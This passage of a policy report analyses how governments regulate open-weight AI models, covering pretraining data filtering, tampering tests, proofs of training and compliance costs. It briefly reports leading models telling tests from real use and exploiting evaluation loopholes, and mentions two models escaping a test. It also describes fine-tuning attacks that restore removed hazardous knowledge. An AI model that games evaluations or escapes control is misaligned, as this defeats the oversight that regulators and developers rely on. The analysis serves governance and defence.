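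The part of the same measure that matters more for open weights requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which explicitly includes fine-tuning attacks, and requires signatories to take into account how they plan to release the model. A company that publishes weights protected only by refusal training would struggle to argue that it had met this requirement, because refusal training can be removed in so few training steps. The Code thus comes close to setting a performance standard for resistance to tampering, but it doesn't specify a number of steps, a budget or a pass mark. Much depends on how strictly the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, interprets "sufficiently".

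Signatories must also send the AI Office a report before they release a model. The report must describe the training data in general terms, list every safety measure and its limitations, and compare the risks of the protected model with those of a model whose full abilities the testers have drawn out. An honest report on a filtered open-weight model would therefore give a regulator much of the information it needs. But this information would come late, because the Code requires a full risk assessment only before release, with lighter tests at intervals during development.

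The Code is looser about stolen weights, since signatories don't have to protect a model from theft if a more capable model can be downloaded. This is a test of marginal risk with the latest open models as the baseline, so each strong open release reduces what other companies have to protect.

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have published open-weight models. The Commission's list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, Nvidia, Xiaomi or Z.AI. The Act still binds these companies when they offer their models in the EU, but the developers of the leading open-weight models have not accepted the Code's wording on fine-tuning attacks.

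### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. It would not have covered Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-V3. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

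SB 53 has no open-source exemption. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. But a company can choose its own safeguards, and the law doesn't require testing modified versions of the model. A plan that relied entirely on refusal training would comply if the company described it truthfully and followed it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

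A less well-known California law, AB 2013, addresses pretraining more directly, though it doesn't require developers to filter their data. Since January 2026, it has required developers to post a summary of their training data if Californians can use their generative AI. They must state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. A developer that filtered out virology would have to mention it in some form, but wouldn't have to reveal how much it removed or how well the filter worked.

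New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have forced developers to consider the risk of tampering before publishing weights, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped it. The amended law is close to California's SB 53. It mainly requires developers to explain their safety plans, though it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

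### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government has relied on agreements with companies. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the text. Outsiders therefore could not check how the framework treated open-weight models, including whether it exempted American ones.

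A separate accord covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for standards on controlling their models and for board reviews, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors might well ask what a company filtered from its training data, but it would be too late to change how finished models were pretrained.

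The administration has also considered restricting open weights. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against a possible ban or limit. According to Masnick, a Techdirt blogger and critic of such restrictions, OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it appeared, but Anthropic, which had never published an open-weight model, did not. The dispute was mostly about whether people should be able to download powerful models at all.

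### Bills in Congress

The first major House proposal of 2026 was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan covering catastrophic risks, the security of their weights and their release decisions. These duties largely mirror the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also have established CAISI, the government's testing centre, in law and had it write voluntary standards.

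In return, Congress would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Filtering pretraining data is part of development, so states could not have required it during that time. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September also overrode state laws, but it added a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

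By December the leading proposals were stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte worked on the original version but has not formally joined the revision. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

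The SAFE AI Act would go furthest of the three bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the bills with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. Most of this would begin only 18 months after the bill became law.

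The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions neither open weights nor pretraining. The draft would let CAISI impose limits on companies' "inputs to the development of frontier models", according to Hashim and colleagues. They read this as a way to slow automated AI research, and "inputs" probably refers mainly to computing power. But training data is also an input, so a regulator might try to use the clause to require companies to filter it.

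The SAFE AI Act could end open releases in practice, depending partly on how much tampering the evaluators account for. The most capable open models might all fail a strict enough test. The bill would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Unless the final text limits liability for modified versions, the developer of an open-weight model would remain exposed to liability for years over copies it can't see or update.

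The objection is stronger against the liability clause. Developers could still release any model that passed testing, and filtering their data well might improve their chances of passing. Open-ended liability would discourage even careful developers, because no pretraining measure can guarantee how other people will use the weights.

The AI Kill Switch Act conflicts more fundamentally with open-weight release. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July after two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A developer cannot do that to a copy someone else has downloaded. Applied literally to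 open-weight models, the requirement would forbid their publication, however carefully the developer had filtered the data.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in March, would require companies to disclose how they build and train their models (*Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) instead proposes a safe harbour for open weights to help the United States compete with Chinese developers. Congress could combine these ideas by offering legal protection to developers that filter their training data and disclose how they did it.

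Congress has weeks left to pass these bills. Any that have not become law will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Whether the First Amendment allows licensing of weights

If Congress required a licence to publish model weights, somebody would almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are particularly hostile to rules that require official permission before publication, known as prior restraints. The Supreme Court has never decided whether model weights count as speech.

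The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon, so the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, two to one, that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

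By contrast, the court in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) upheld an order requiring a magazine to take down a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech, but found that the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Under this approach, a law must serve a substantial government interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

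Weights seem easier to regulate than source code, because programmers read each other's code but nobody learns much by reading trillions of numbers set by an algorithm. Opponents of licensing can reply that researchers publish weights to share their results, and that a language model's main function is to produce text. The first argument seems stronger for a rule that covers only help with weapons, but a court could reasonably go either way.

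The form of the rule would affect its chances in court. A law that listed subjects to remove from training data would single out text by its content, and courts usually uphold such laws only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing biological attacks is surely a compelling interest, but narrow tailoring would be harder to show for a broad filter like the strong one in *Deep Ignorance*, which probably removed mostly harmless documents. A limit on what the finished model can do after tampering looks more like the rule in *Corley*. This is a legal reason to prefer a performance standard, with filtering as one way to meet it.

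A licensing system would also need precise criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court, which the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Disclosure rules are legally safer, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other disputed categories of content. A duty to report test scores and filtering methods would be easier to defend because it concerns facts rather than a company's opinions.

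### China

China already has rules on filtering training data, but for a different purpose. Its measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that serve the public to obtain training data lawfully and improve its quality. In 2024 the national standards committee TC260 added detailed requirements. A developer must sample each source, reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, and filter the remaining text with keywords, classifiers or manual checks. China made these requirements a national standard in 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators rely on such requirements when deciding whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

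This is in practice a fairly strong design standard for training data. Its 31 categories of risk include inciting subversion of the state, pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but they don't target scientific knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so a company that only published weights might fall outside them, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also run chatbots.

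TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* comes closer to recommending the kind of filtering studied in *Deep Ignorance*. Its first version, from 2024, recommended that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. The framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance that developers are not legally required to follow. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 also recommends that open-source developers and communities agree on clearer rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties.

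Tse and colleagues go further in a voluntary framework published in November 2026. They started from an earlier framework for advanced models and checked which of its safeguards still work after a model's weights are released. Identity checks and content filters, for instance, do not. They conclude that efforts to reduce risk have to move "upstream to pre-training and outward to the broader ecosystem", which includes hosting sites and companies that adapt models.

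The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights in full if the risk would stay acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. A yellow model should have a restricted or staged release, for example through an API first. A red model should not be released until the developer has reduced the risk and assessed it again. Filtering can move a model towards green, but the framework doesn't make it compulsory and recommends combining it with other defences. It also sets no numerical limit for tampering, so each developer has to judge where the boundaries lie.

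Z.AI's role in writing a document with this conclusion is significant because the company is a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models. But Z.AI would be judging its own models, and nobody can penalise it for placing one in the wrong zone.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

No binding rule in the European Union, California, New York or China, and no US federal law, requires developers to keep dangerous scientific or technical knowledge out of an open-weight model during pretraining. EU law comes closest. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk, and the Code of Practice treats resistance to fine-tuning as part of doing so. The AI Office would not need new legislation to publish guidance on how much fine-tuning a model should withstand.

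| Instrument | Status | Open-weight models | Pretraining | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | Covered, with lighter duties unless the model has systemic risk | Summary of training content; fuller documentation if not exempt | Management-based, with disclosure and testing |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Covered if the model has systemic risk | Filtering is one example of a safeguard | Management-based, with testing |
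| California SB 53 | Binding | Covered above 10²⁶ calculations | No specific duty | Management-based, with disclosure |
| California AB 2013 | Binding | Covered | Developers disclose whether and why they cleaned the data | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Covered if very large | No specific duty | Management-based, with disclosure |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary; unpublished as of September 2026 | Not public | Not public | Testing |
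| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Government could block dangerous models | No binding safety standards | Testing by independent bodies |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Licence needed before release of an advanced model | Not a stated aim | Licensing and testing |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before release | Possible limits on "inputs" | Performance standards and testing |
| China's generative AI measures and data standard | Measures binding; standard formally recommended | Covered when a company offers a public service | Filtering of illegal and harmful content | Design standard |
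| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* | Guidance | Covered | First version recommended excluding data on weapons | Recommended practices |
| Framework by Tse and colleagues | Voluntary | Written for the most capable ones | Filtering recommended among other defences | Management-based, with tampering tests |

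## How compliance could be checked

Most existing rules depend on developers' own accounts of what they did, and developers of open-weight models write little about safety measures during pretraining. A regulator could have executives sign those accounts, inspect the training data, test the finished weights, or demand mathematical proof of how the developer trained the model. Only testing the weights is both practical today and independent of the developer's honesty.

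### What developers disclose

Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, and read the technical report for each one's most popular model. Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing or cleaning training data for safety. The reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences about it, those from OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft had a paragraph, and IBM's had a whole section. Some of these passages described later stages of training rather than pretraining. The four reports that didn't mention choosing or cleaning data for safety included those on DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after deliberate tampering.

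Casper and colleagues warn that a company may use a safeguard without mentioning it. They also recorded only how much information each report contained, without judging whether the safeguards worked.

Newer reports are not clearly better. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 models and model groups, published up to August 2026, against 24 questions about pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24. Twenty-three of them gave the size of the training data, but only 14 adequately explained why the developers had processed it as they did, and none adequately described the mix of subjects. The remaining 14 of the 41 entries, which also shared training code and data resources, averaged 16.07.

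Disclosure often shrinks from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six entries. The scoring questions cover all data processing, including removing duplicates, so a low score doesn't show that a company skipped safety filtering. But a regulator who relied on published reports usually couldn't tell whether the company had skipped it.

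Moonshot's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro, published after that survey, is more informative because it gives test scores with and without the hacking material. Outsiders still have to trust the company about what it removed.

### Signed statements

A law could require a named executive to state under oath which subjects the company filtered out, at which stages, how many documents it removed and how it checked the filter. This would cost very little. It would also make lying riskier, because an employee who knew the truth could report a specific false statement.

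Without such an employee, the regulator might never find out. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers tend to make "general and unverifiable claims" about training data in model cards, the short documents they publish with a model. Even a true statement may not help much, as OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss showed.

### Inspecting the data and the filter logs

An inspector could read the logs of what a filter removed and search the remaining data for risky documents it missed. Reading a random sample would not be enough. An inspector who reads n random documents and finds nothing risky can be 95 percent confident that the share of risky documents is below about 3/n. For a sample of 10,000, that limit is 0.03 percent. In a collection of 410 million documents, the size used for *Deep Ignorance*, that would still allow about 123,000 risky ones.

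The inspector would need access to all the training data to run a classifier over it. This takes relatively little computation, since building and running the *Deep Ignorance* filter took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

Developers have strong reasons to withhold their training records. Their choice of data is a valuable trade secret, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicts that commercial concerns will make them reluctant to hand the records over. An inspector's notes on which books a company had used might also become evidence in a copyright lawsuit. A leaked filter log would lead attackers to the documents the filter had removed.

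Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggest a partial solution. The developer would give the inspector only a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. It would supply the full data only on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. A government could also compare these hashes with those of documents on its own secret list. But changing a single character in a file changes its hash completely, so this comparison would miss a reformatted or paraphrased copy.

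Even a thorough inspection could miss a violation, because a developer could show the inspector compliant data and train on something else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that a developer did not use a given dataset as a task for future research. One approach it mentions is membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. This method might detect a forbidden document, but it could not prove compliance, because the model may have learned the same facts from a text nobody checked.

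### Testing the weights

Testers can find out what a model can do with only its weights, without the training data. A developer that is about to publish the weights has little reason to keep them from a regulator.

Prompting the intact model is not enough to check compliance. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the worst behaviour testers find this way is only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. The researchers used eight methods to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn risky biology, then attacked the resulting models with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering. A form of circuit breaking did best overall, cutting the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70 to 26 percent. The best prompt attack raised that score only to 28 percent, while the best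 tampering attack raised it to 66 percent.

Tse and colleagues say that testing a model after hostile fine-tuning is necessary before any open-weight release, and that auditors need full access to the weights and internal states. Few developers seem to run such tests. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously evaluate what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards.

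A failed test is strong evidence because the evaluators can show a court what the altered model does. A pass shows only that these evaluators did not succeed with their methods and budget, so the rule has to define the attack exactly.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) offers a way to do this. Suppose evaluators fine-tune a model on a set of dangerous documents, and L(t) is its average prediction error on them after t steps. The hitting time is

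T = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε

Here ε is the level of error at which the evaluators consider the ability restored. If the error never falls that low, T is infinite. For example, a rule could require T to exceed 2,000 steps. But it would also have to specify which weights the evaluators may change, which training algorithm and step size they use, and how they select examples. The paper averages over random differences between runs, but a regulator should use the fastest run, as an attacker would.

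As the paper's title indicates, showing how much information a developer removed doesn't alone prove that the model resists tampering. A regulator also can't assume that a filter will protect a new model just because it protected an earlier one.

Test results depend heavily on the evaluators' effort. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changes as minor as a different prompt template or learning-rate schedule have overturned published conclusions about defences. Casper and colleagues say that testing every variation would take too much computing, and that nobody yet knows which variations are redundant. If one long attack on a model as large as Kimi K3 cost $20,000, trying nine attacks at 40 settings each, as Hossain and colleagues did on much smaller models, would cost about $7 million. Besides fine-tuning a model, attackers can delete some of its weights, compress them, or merge the model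 with another, and researchers have rarely tested defences against these methods.

Tests on the weights can also provide indirect evidence about the training data. Evaluators could fine-tune a model on harmless text, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. If its score on risky biology then rose sharply, that would suggest that the developer had suppressed the knowledge without filtering it out of the training data. This would not be proof, because harmless fine-tuning also restored part of the missing ability in filtered protein models.

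### How developers could tune a model to the test

Developers could tailor their filters and defences to a test they know in advance. Public testing toolkits, such as the one Hossain and colleagues built, make results easier to compare but also make this tailoring easier. Tse and colleagues write that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Fine-tuning probably reduces this problem, because it trains the model to give answers it might otherwise withhold.

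Auditors can prevent some of this by choosing the test material only after the developer has committed to a fixed set of weights, as *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes. The developer then can't adjust the model to suit the questions. The paper's system also uses cryptography to prove a model's score without revealing its weights, which would be useful for closed models. For an open-weight model, the developer could give the regulator the file and publish its hash. The evaluators would then choose their questions and attacks, and anyone who later downloaded the model could check that it was the file the evaluators had tested.

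Evaluators can keep the questions secret because they run the model on their own computers. They should still publish the list of subjects, the amount of tampering allowed and some sample questions, since developers must plan their filtering before training starts. The evaluators' collection of dangerous documents would need protection, but a government laboratory could guard one collection more easily than inspectors could guard every company's filter logs.

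Outsiders can repeat the test once the weights are public, and independent researchers have exposed weak defences this way before. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing. A rule should forbid such obstacles. The developer can't recall the model if outsiders find a problem after release, but the prospect of outside testing gives the developer and the official evaluators a reason to be careful.

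### Proof of training

To prove that it left out certain data, a developer would have to show exactly which data produced the published weights. Choi and colleagues call a procedure for doing this a proof of training data. In their version, the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but that would take as much computation as training the model.

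One proposed set of checks uses about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, plus any retraining. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so each saved copy of the model should do unusually well on the data that the developer says was used just before that copy was saved. The verifier tests this on a small sample of the data and repeats only the segments of training that look suspicious. The developer must also calculate the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset later that fits the same training transcript.

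Choi and colleagues tested this method mainly on a model with 124 million parameters. They acknowledge that it would miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few segments. That is a serious weakness here, because a developer could hide a small collection of virology papers this way. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist in advance.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the model at every step and replay a random 1 percent of steps during training. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent. They detected altered data almost every time when they spread the changes evenly through training. If a developer instead falsified only n steps, and replay was the only way to catch it, its chance of escaping detection would be 0.99ⁿ. The longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used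 about 300 million tokens. At 4 million tokens per step, a developer could fit that much hidden data into 75 steps and escape 47 percent of the time. Replaying 5 percent of steps would cut this to about 2 percent but would take more computation. To catch a developer that falsely claims to have left out a document, the verifier needs access to both the training data and the weights.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) publishes everything needed to reproduce any single training step exactly. Checking the whole run is not feasible on ordinary hardware, so the project asks many volunteers to check different parts. This works only if the developer is willing to publish its data.

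Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle avoid that exposure. These cryptographic proofs let anyone check that a computation was correct without seeing the private data it used. The developer would publish a hash of the dataset and prove that training on it produced the released weights. The developer could also prove that a public classifier had flagged none of the documents.

The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic on small numbers, while these proofs need exact arithmetic, often on much larger numbers, and must account for every intermediate result. If proving a full training run also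 cost a thousand times as much as the run itself, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $100 billion.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an earlier estimate that put the burden of such verification at about 500,000 times that of training itself. It argues that a different design could add only 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. The developer would publish hashes of its data and intermediate results, a device would record the traffic between its computers, and an auditor would demand proofs for randomly chosen parts of the run. The paper estimates that a working version is about three years away and lists thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which include several leading open-weight models.

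Even a perfect proof that a developer's pretraining data had passed a classifier would not guarantee that the data was safe, because the classifier could have missed a dangerous document.

### Which rule a regulator could enforce

| Way of checking | Access needed | Cost | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The developer's account | Very low | That the developer made the claim and is answerable if it is false |
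| Inspection of data and filter logs | All training data, in a secure place | About 1 percent of training computation, plus staff | What the inspected data contain, but not that the developer used only those data |
| Tests of the weights, including after fine-tuning | The weights | About $50 for one long attack on a small model; possibly millions of dollars for a wide search on the largest | That a model fails the limit; a pass covers only the attacks tried |
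| Replay of selected training steps | Data, code, saved copies of the model and suitable hardware | From 1.3 percent of training computation in one method to 19 percent more training time in another | That the records probably match the training, though small additions may escape |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole run | Hashes and the proof | At least 1,000 times the training itself with current methods | That the developer followed the stated procedure on the stated data |

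A rule that only requires filtering would be the hardest to enforce. The regulator would need to see the training data, establish that the developer had trained on nothing else, and judge whether the filter was good enough. Under a management-based rule, anyone can see whether a company has published a plan, but checking whether the company followed it raises the same difficulties.

A performance standard is the easiest option to enforce. The regulator needs only the weights to test the model and can refuse permission to publish if it fails, without having to prove anything about the company's data or intentions.

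This also makes the presumption in favour of developers that filter more workable. To claim it, a developer would sign a statement describing its filter and lodge a hash of its training data before training began. The evaluators would test the finished model. If its dangerous knowledge returned within a few dozen training steps, or after fine-tuning on harmless text, the developer would lose the presumption and the regulator could order an inspection of the data. The hash would make it harder for the developer to substitute a cleaner dataset for the inspection. Inspections would be rare, and most developers would never have to show anyone their data.

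The main weakness is still the lack of a standard tampering test. Before setting a pass mark, a regulator could have two independent teams test each covered model for a year and publish both results. If the teams often disagreed about which models were safe, the regulator would not be ready to use the test to decide whether a company may release a model's weights.

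## What compliance costs and what it means for smaller developers

Filtering pretraining data takes little compute compared with training a model. Labelled examples, tests and failed attempts can cost far more, and they are the greatest burden for developers whose models are cheap to train. Most small firms would pay nothing directly, because they adapt models that others have pretrained.

### The computing cost of a filter

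The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.86 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. By the usual approximation, one training run takes

6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² calculations

O'Brien and colleagues measured 3.14 × 10²² calculations, about 40 percent more, mainly because they saved memory by repeating some calculations instead of storing the results. Each of their Nvidia H100 chips performed 558 trillion calculations a second, so a run took 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips. A run would cost about $46,000 at the late November 2026 rental price of $2.95 per H100 an hour, reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. Those two prices put the cost of a run between roughly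 $43,000 and $55,000.

Building and running the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 0.83 percent of the training total. At the speed the chips reached during training, that would take 130 chip-hours and cost about $385. But the filtering occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, which is 2,880 chip-hours, or $8,500. That equals 18 percent of the chip-hours spent on training. The chips were probably underused for much of that time, since a small classifier can't keep them as busy as training does. A more efficient version should cost between $385 and $8,500.

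The share falls as models grow. The filter goes through each document once, however large the model that will later train on it, so its cost depends on the amount of data. Training costs depend on both the data and the model's size:

filtering share ≈ (B + c × tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × tokens)

Here B is the number of calculations needed to build the filter once, about 1.8 × 10²⁰ in *Deep Ignorance*, and c is the number needed to run it on each token, about 140 million. With trillions of tokens, B hardly matters, and doubling the model's parameters roughly halves the share.

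The table applies these figures to three larger models. One is the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, which Swiss public institutions trained on 15 trillion tokens and released in 2025.

| Model | One training run | Filtering, estimated from the number of calculations | Filtering, at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | $46,000 | $385 (0.8%) | $8,500 (18%) |
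| DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion used per token | $4.8 million | $3,300 (0.07%) | $229,000 (4.7%) |
| Apertus, 70 billion | $9.3 million | $3,400 (0.04%) | $232,000 (2.5%) |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | $56 million | $3,500 (0.006%) | $241,000 (0.4%) |

These rough estimates assume the same chips working at the same speed, and leave out salaries and all the experiments that come before a final run. Even the highest estimated costs would not stop a company that can afford to train a leading model.

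### Costs the estimate leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to pay experts to label papers, because WMDP's creators had already spent more than $200,000 on the test's documents and questions. That is over four times the price of one *Deep Ignorance* training run. A developer filtering a subject with no such collection would have to hire specialists.

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter for English text. Casper and colleagues say the internet's many languages are one reason filtering at this scale is hard. Apertus's training data covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of it was not in English. A developer could translate the word list into the dozen or so languages in which scientists publish most, but would need labelled documents in each one to know how much the filter missed. Mistakes also do more damage in a language with only a few thousand documents,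 because its speakers might need all of them, whereas losing 8 percent of English web pages leaves plenty.

A failed filter could cost far more than a working one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its filter will turn out to be useless after training, forcing it to start again. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, the expected loss is 5 percent of $56 million, or $2.8 million, more than ten times the highest estimate for the filtering itself. The developer can reduce this risk by first training a small model on the same filtered data, then testing the large one at intervals during training. But the small model may not learn enough from the documents the filter missed to reveal the problem.

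The *Deep Ignorance* project gives an idea of what trial and error costs. A $476,000 computing contract covered all of its pretraining runs, and that is about ten times the current price of a single run. The cloud company CoreWeave also donated chips for developing the filters. The researchers were comparing several filters, so a developer copying their method would need fewer runs.

Testing a model before release adds to the expense. A long attack on a small model costs about $50, so trying nine attacks at 40 settings each would cost about $18,000, or about 40 percent of the price of training the *Deep Ignorance* model. A regulator could reasonably ask for fewer attacks on a model too small to be very dangerous.

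There is little information about the cost of paperwork. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the EU's Code of Practice gives no figure and says only that managing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". It also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that was for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the AI Act. A bill of that size would be about 1 percent of the cost of training Llama 3.1 and 13 times the cost of training the *Deep Ignorance* model.

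### What biologists and defenders lose

The standard tests suggest that filtering does little harm to a model's general usefulness. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say this surprised them and that they now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But those tests cover reading, everyday reasoning and a wide range of school and university subjects, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of virology without much effect on its average score.

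The test used to show that the filter works also measures the loss of knowledge that biologists use. Its questions cover viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells during gene therapy, and techniques for altering viruses that vaccine researchers also use. One question asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves, which a medical student might well need to know. The word list includes the Asian tiger mosquito, an enzyme that laboratories use for routine DNA tests, and Newcastle disease virus, which kills poultry. The strong filter must have removed some pages on farming and public health too. O'Brien and colleagues did not test how useful the filtered models were to working scientists.

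Legitimate users can easily restore some of the knowledge that a filter removes. A virologist can give the published model the relevant papers and work on a private computer, and a laboratory can fine-tune the model on its own collection. Attackers can do both too, so any workaround that legitimate users can carry out on their own makes the filter less of a burden but also less protective.

Developers could try to separate the two groups by training a fuller version of the model on the removed documents and hosting it on their own servers, where only vetted users could access it. If these documents made up 8 percent of the training text, the extra training would cost roughly 8 percent as much as the original run, or about $4,000 for the *Deep Ignorance* model and $4.5 million for one like Llama 3.1. A developer that used removable modules would already have the fuller version. Small developers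 may not have enough servers to host it, and a hospital that chose an open-weight model to keep patient records in-house would have to send them to the developer's servers to use the fuller version.

Letting vetted users download the fuller version would avoid these problems but provide little security. Under the European Commission (2025) guidelines, a developer can verify users and still count as releasing an open-source model, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But an open-source licence under the AI Act must let people redistribute the model, so any approved user could legally post it for everyone. To control the fuller version, a developer would need a more restrictive licence, and the model could still leak.

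Vetting is also easier in biology than in computer security. Researchers who work with dangerous viruses mostly belong to universities, companies or government laboratories that can vouch for them. The people who defend software include volunteers who maintain free programs and technicians who work alone at small firms. A vetting scheme would probably exclude many of them, and they have the most to lose because a security filter would remove from models the skills they use every day.

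### Which companies would have to comply

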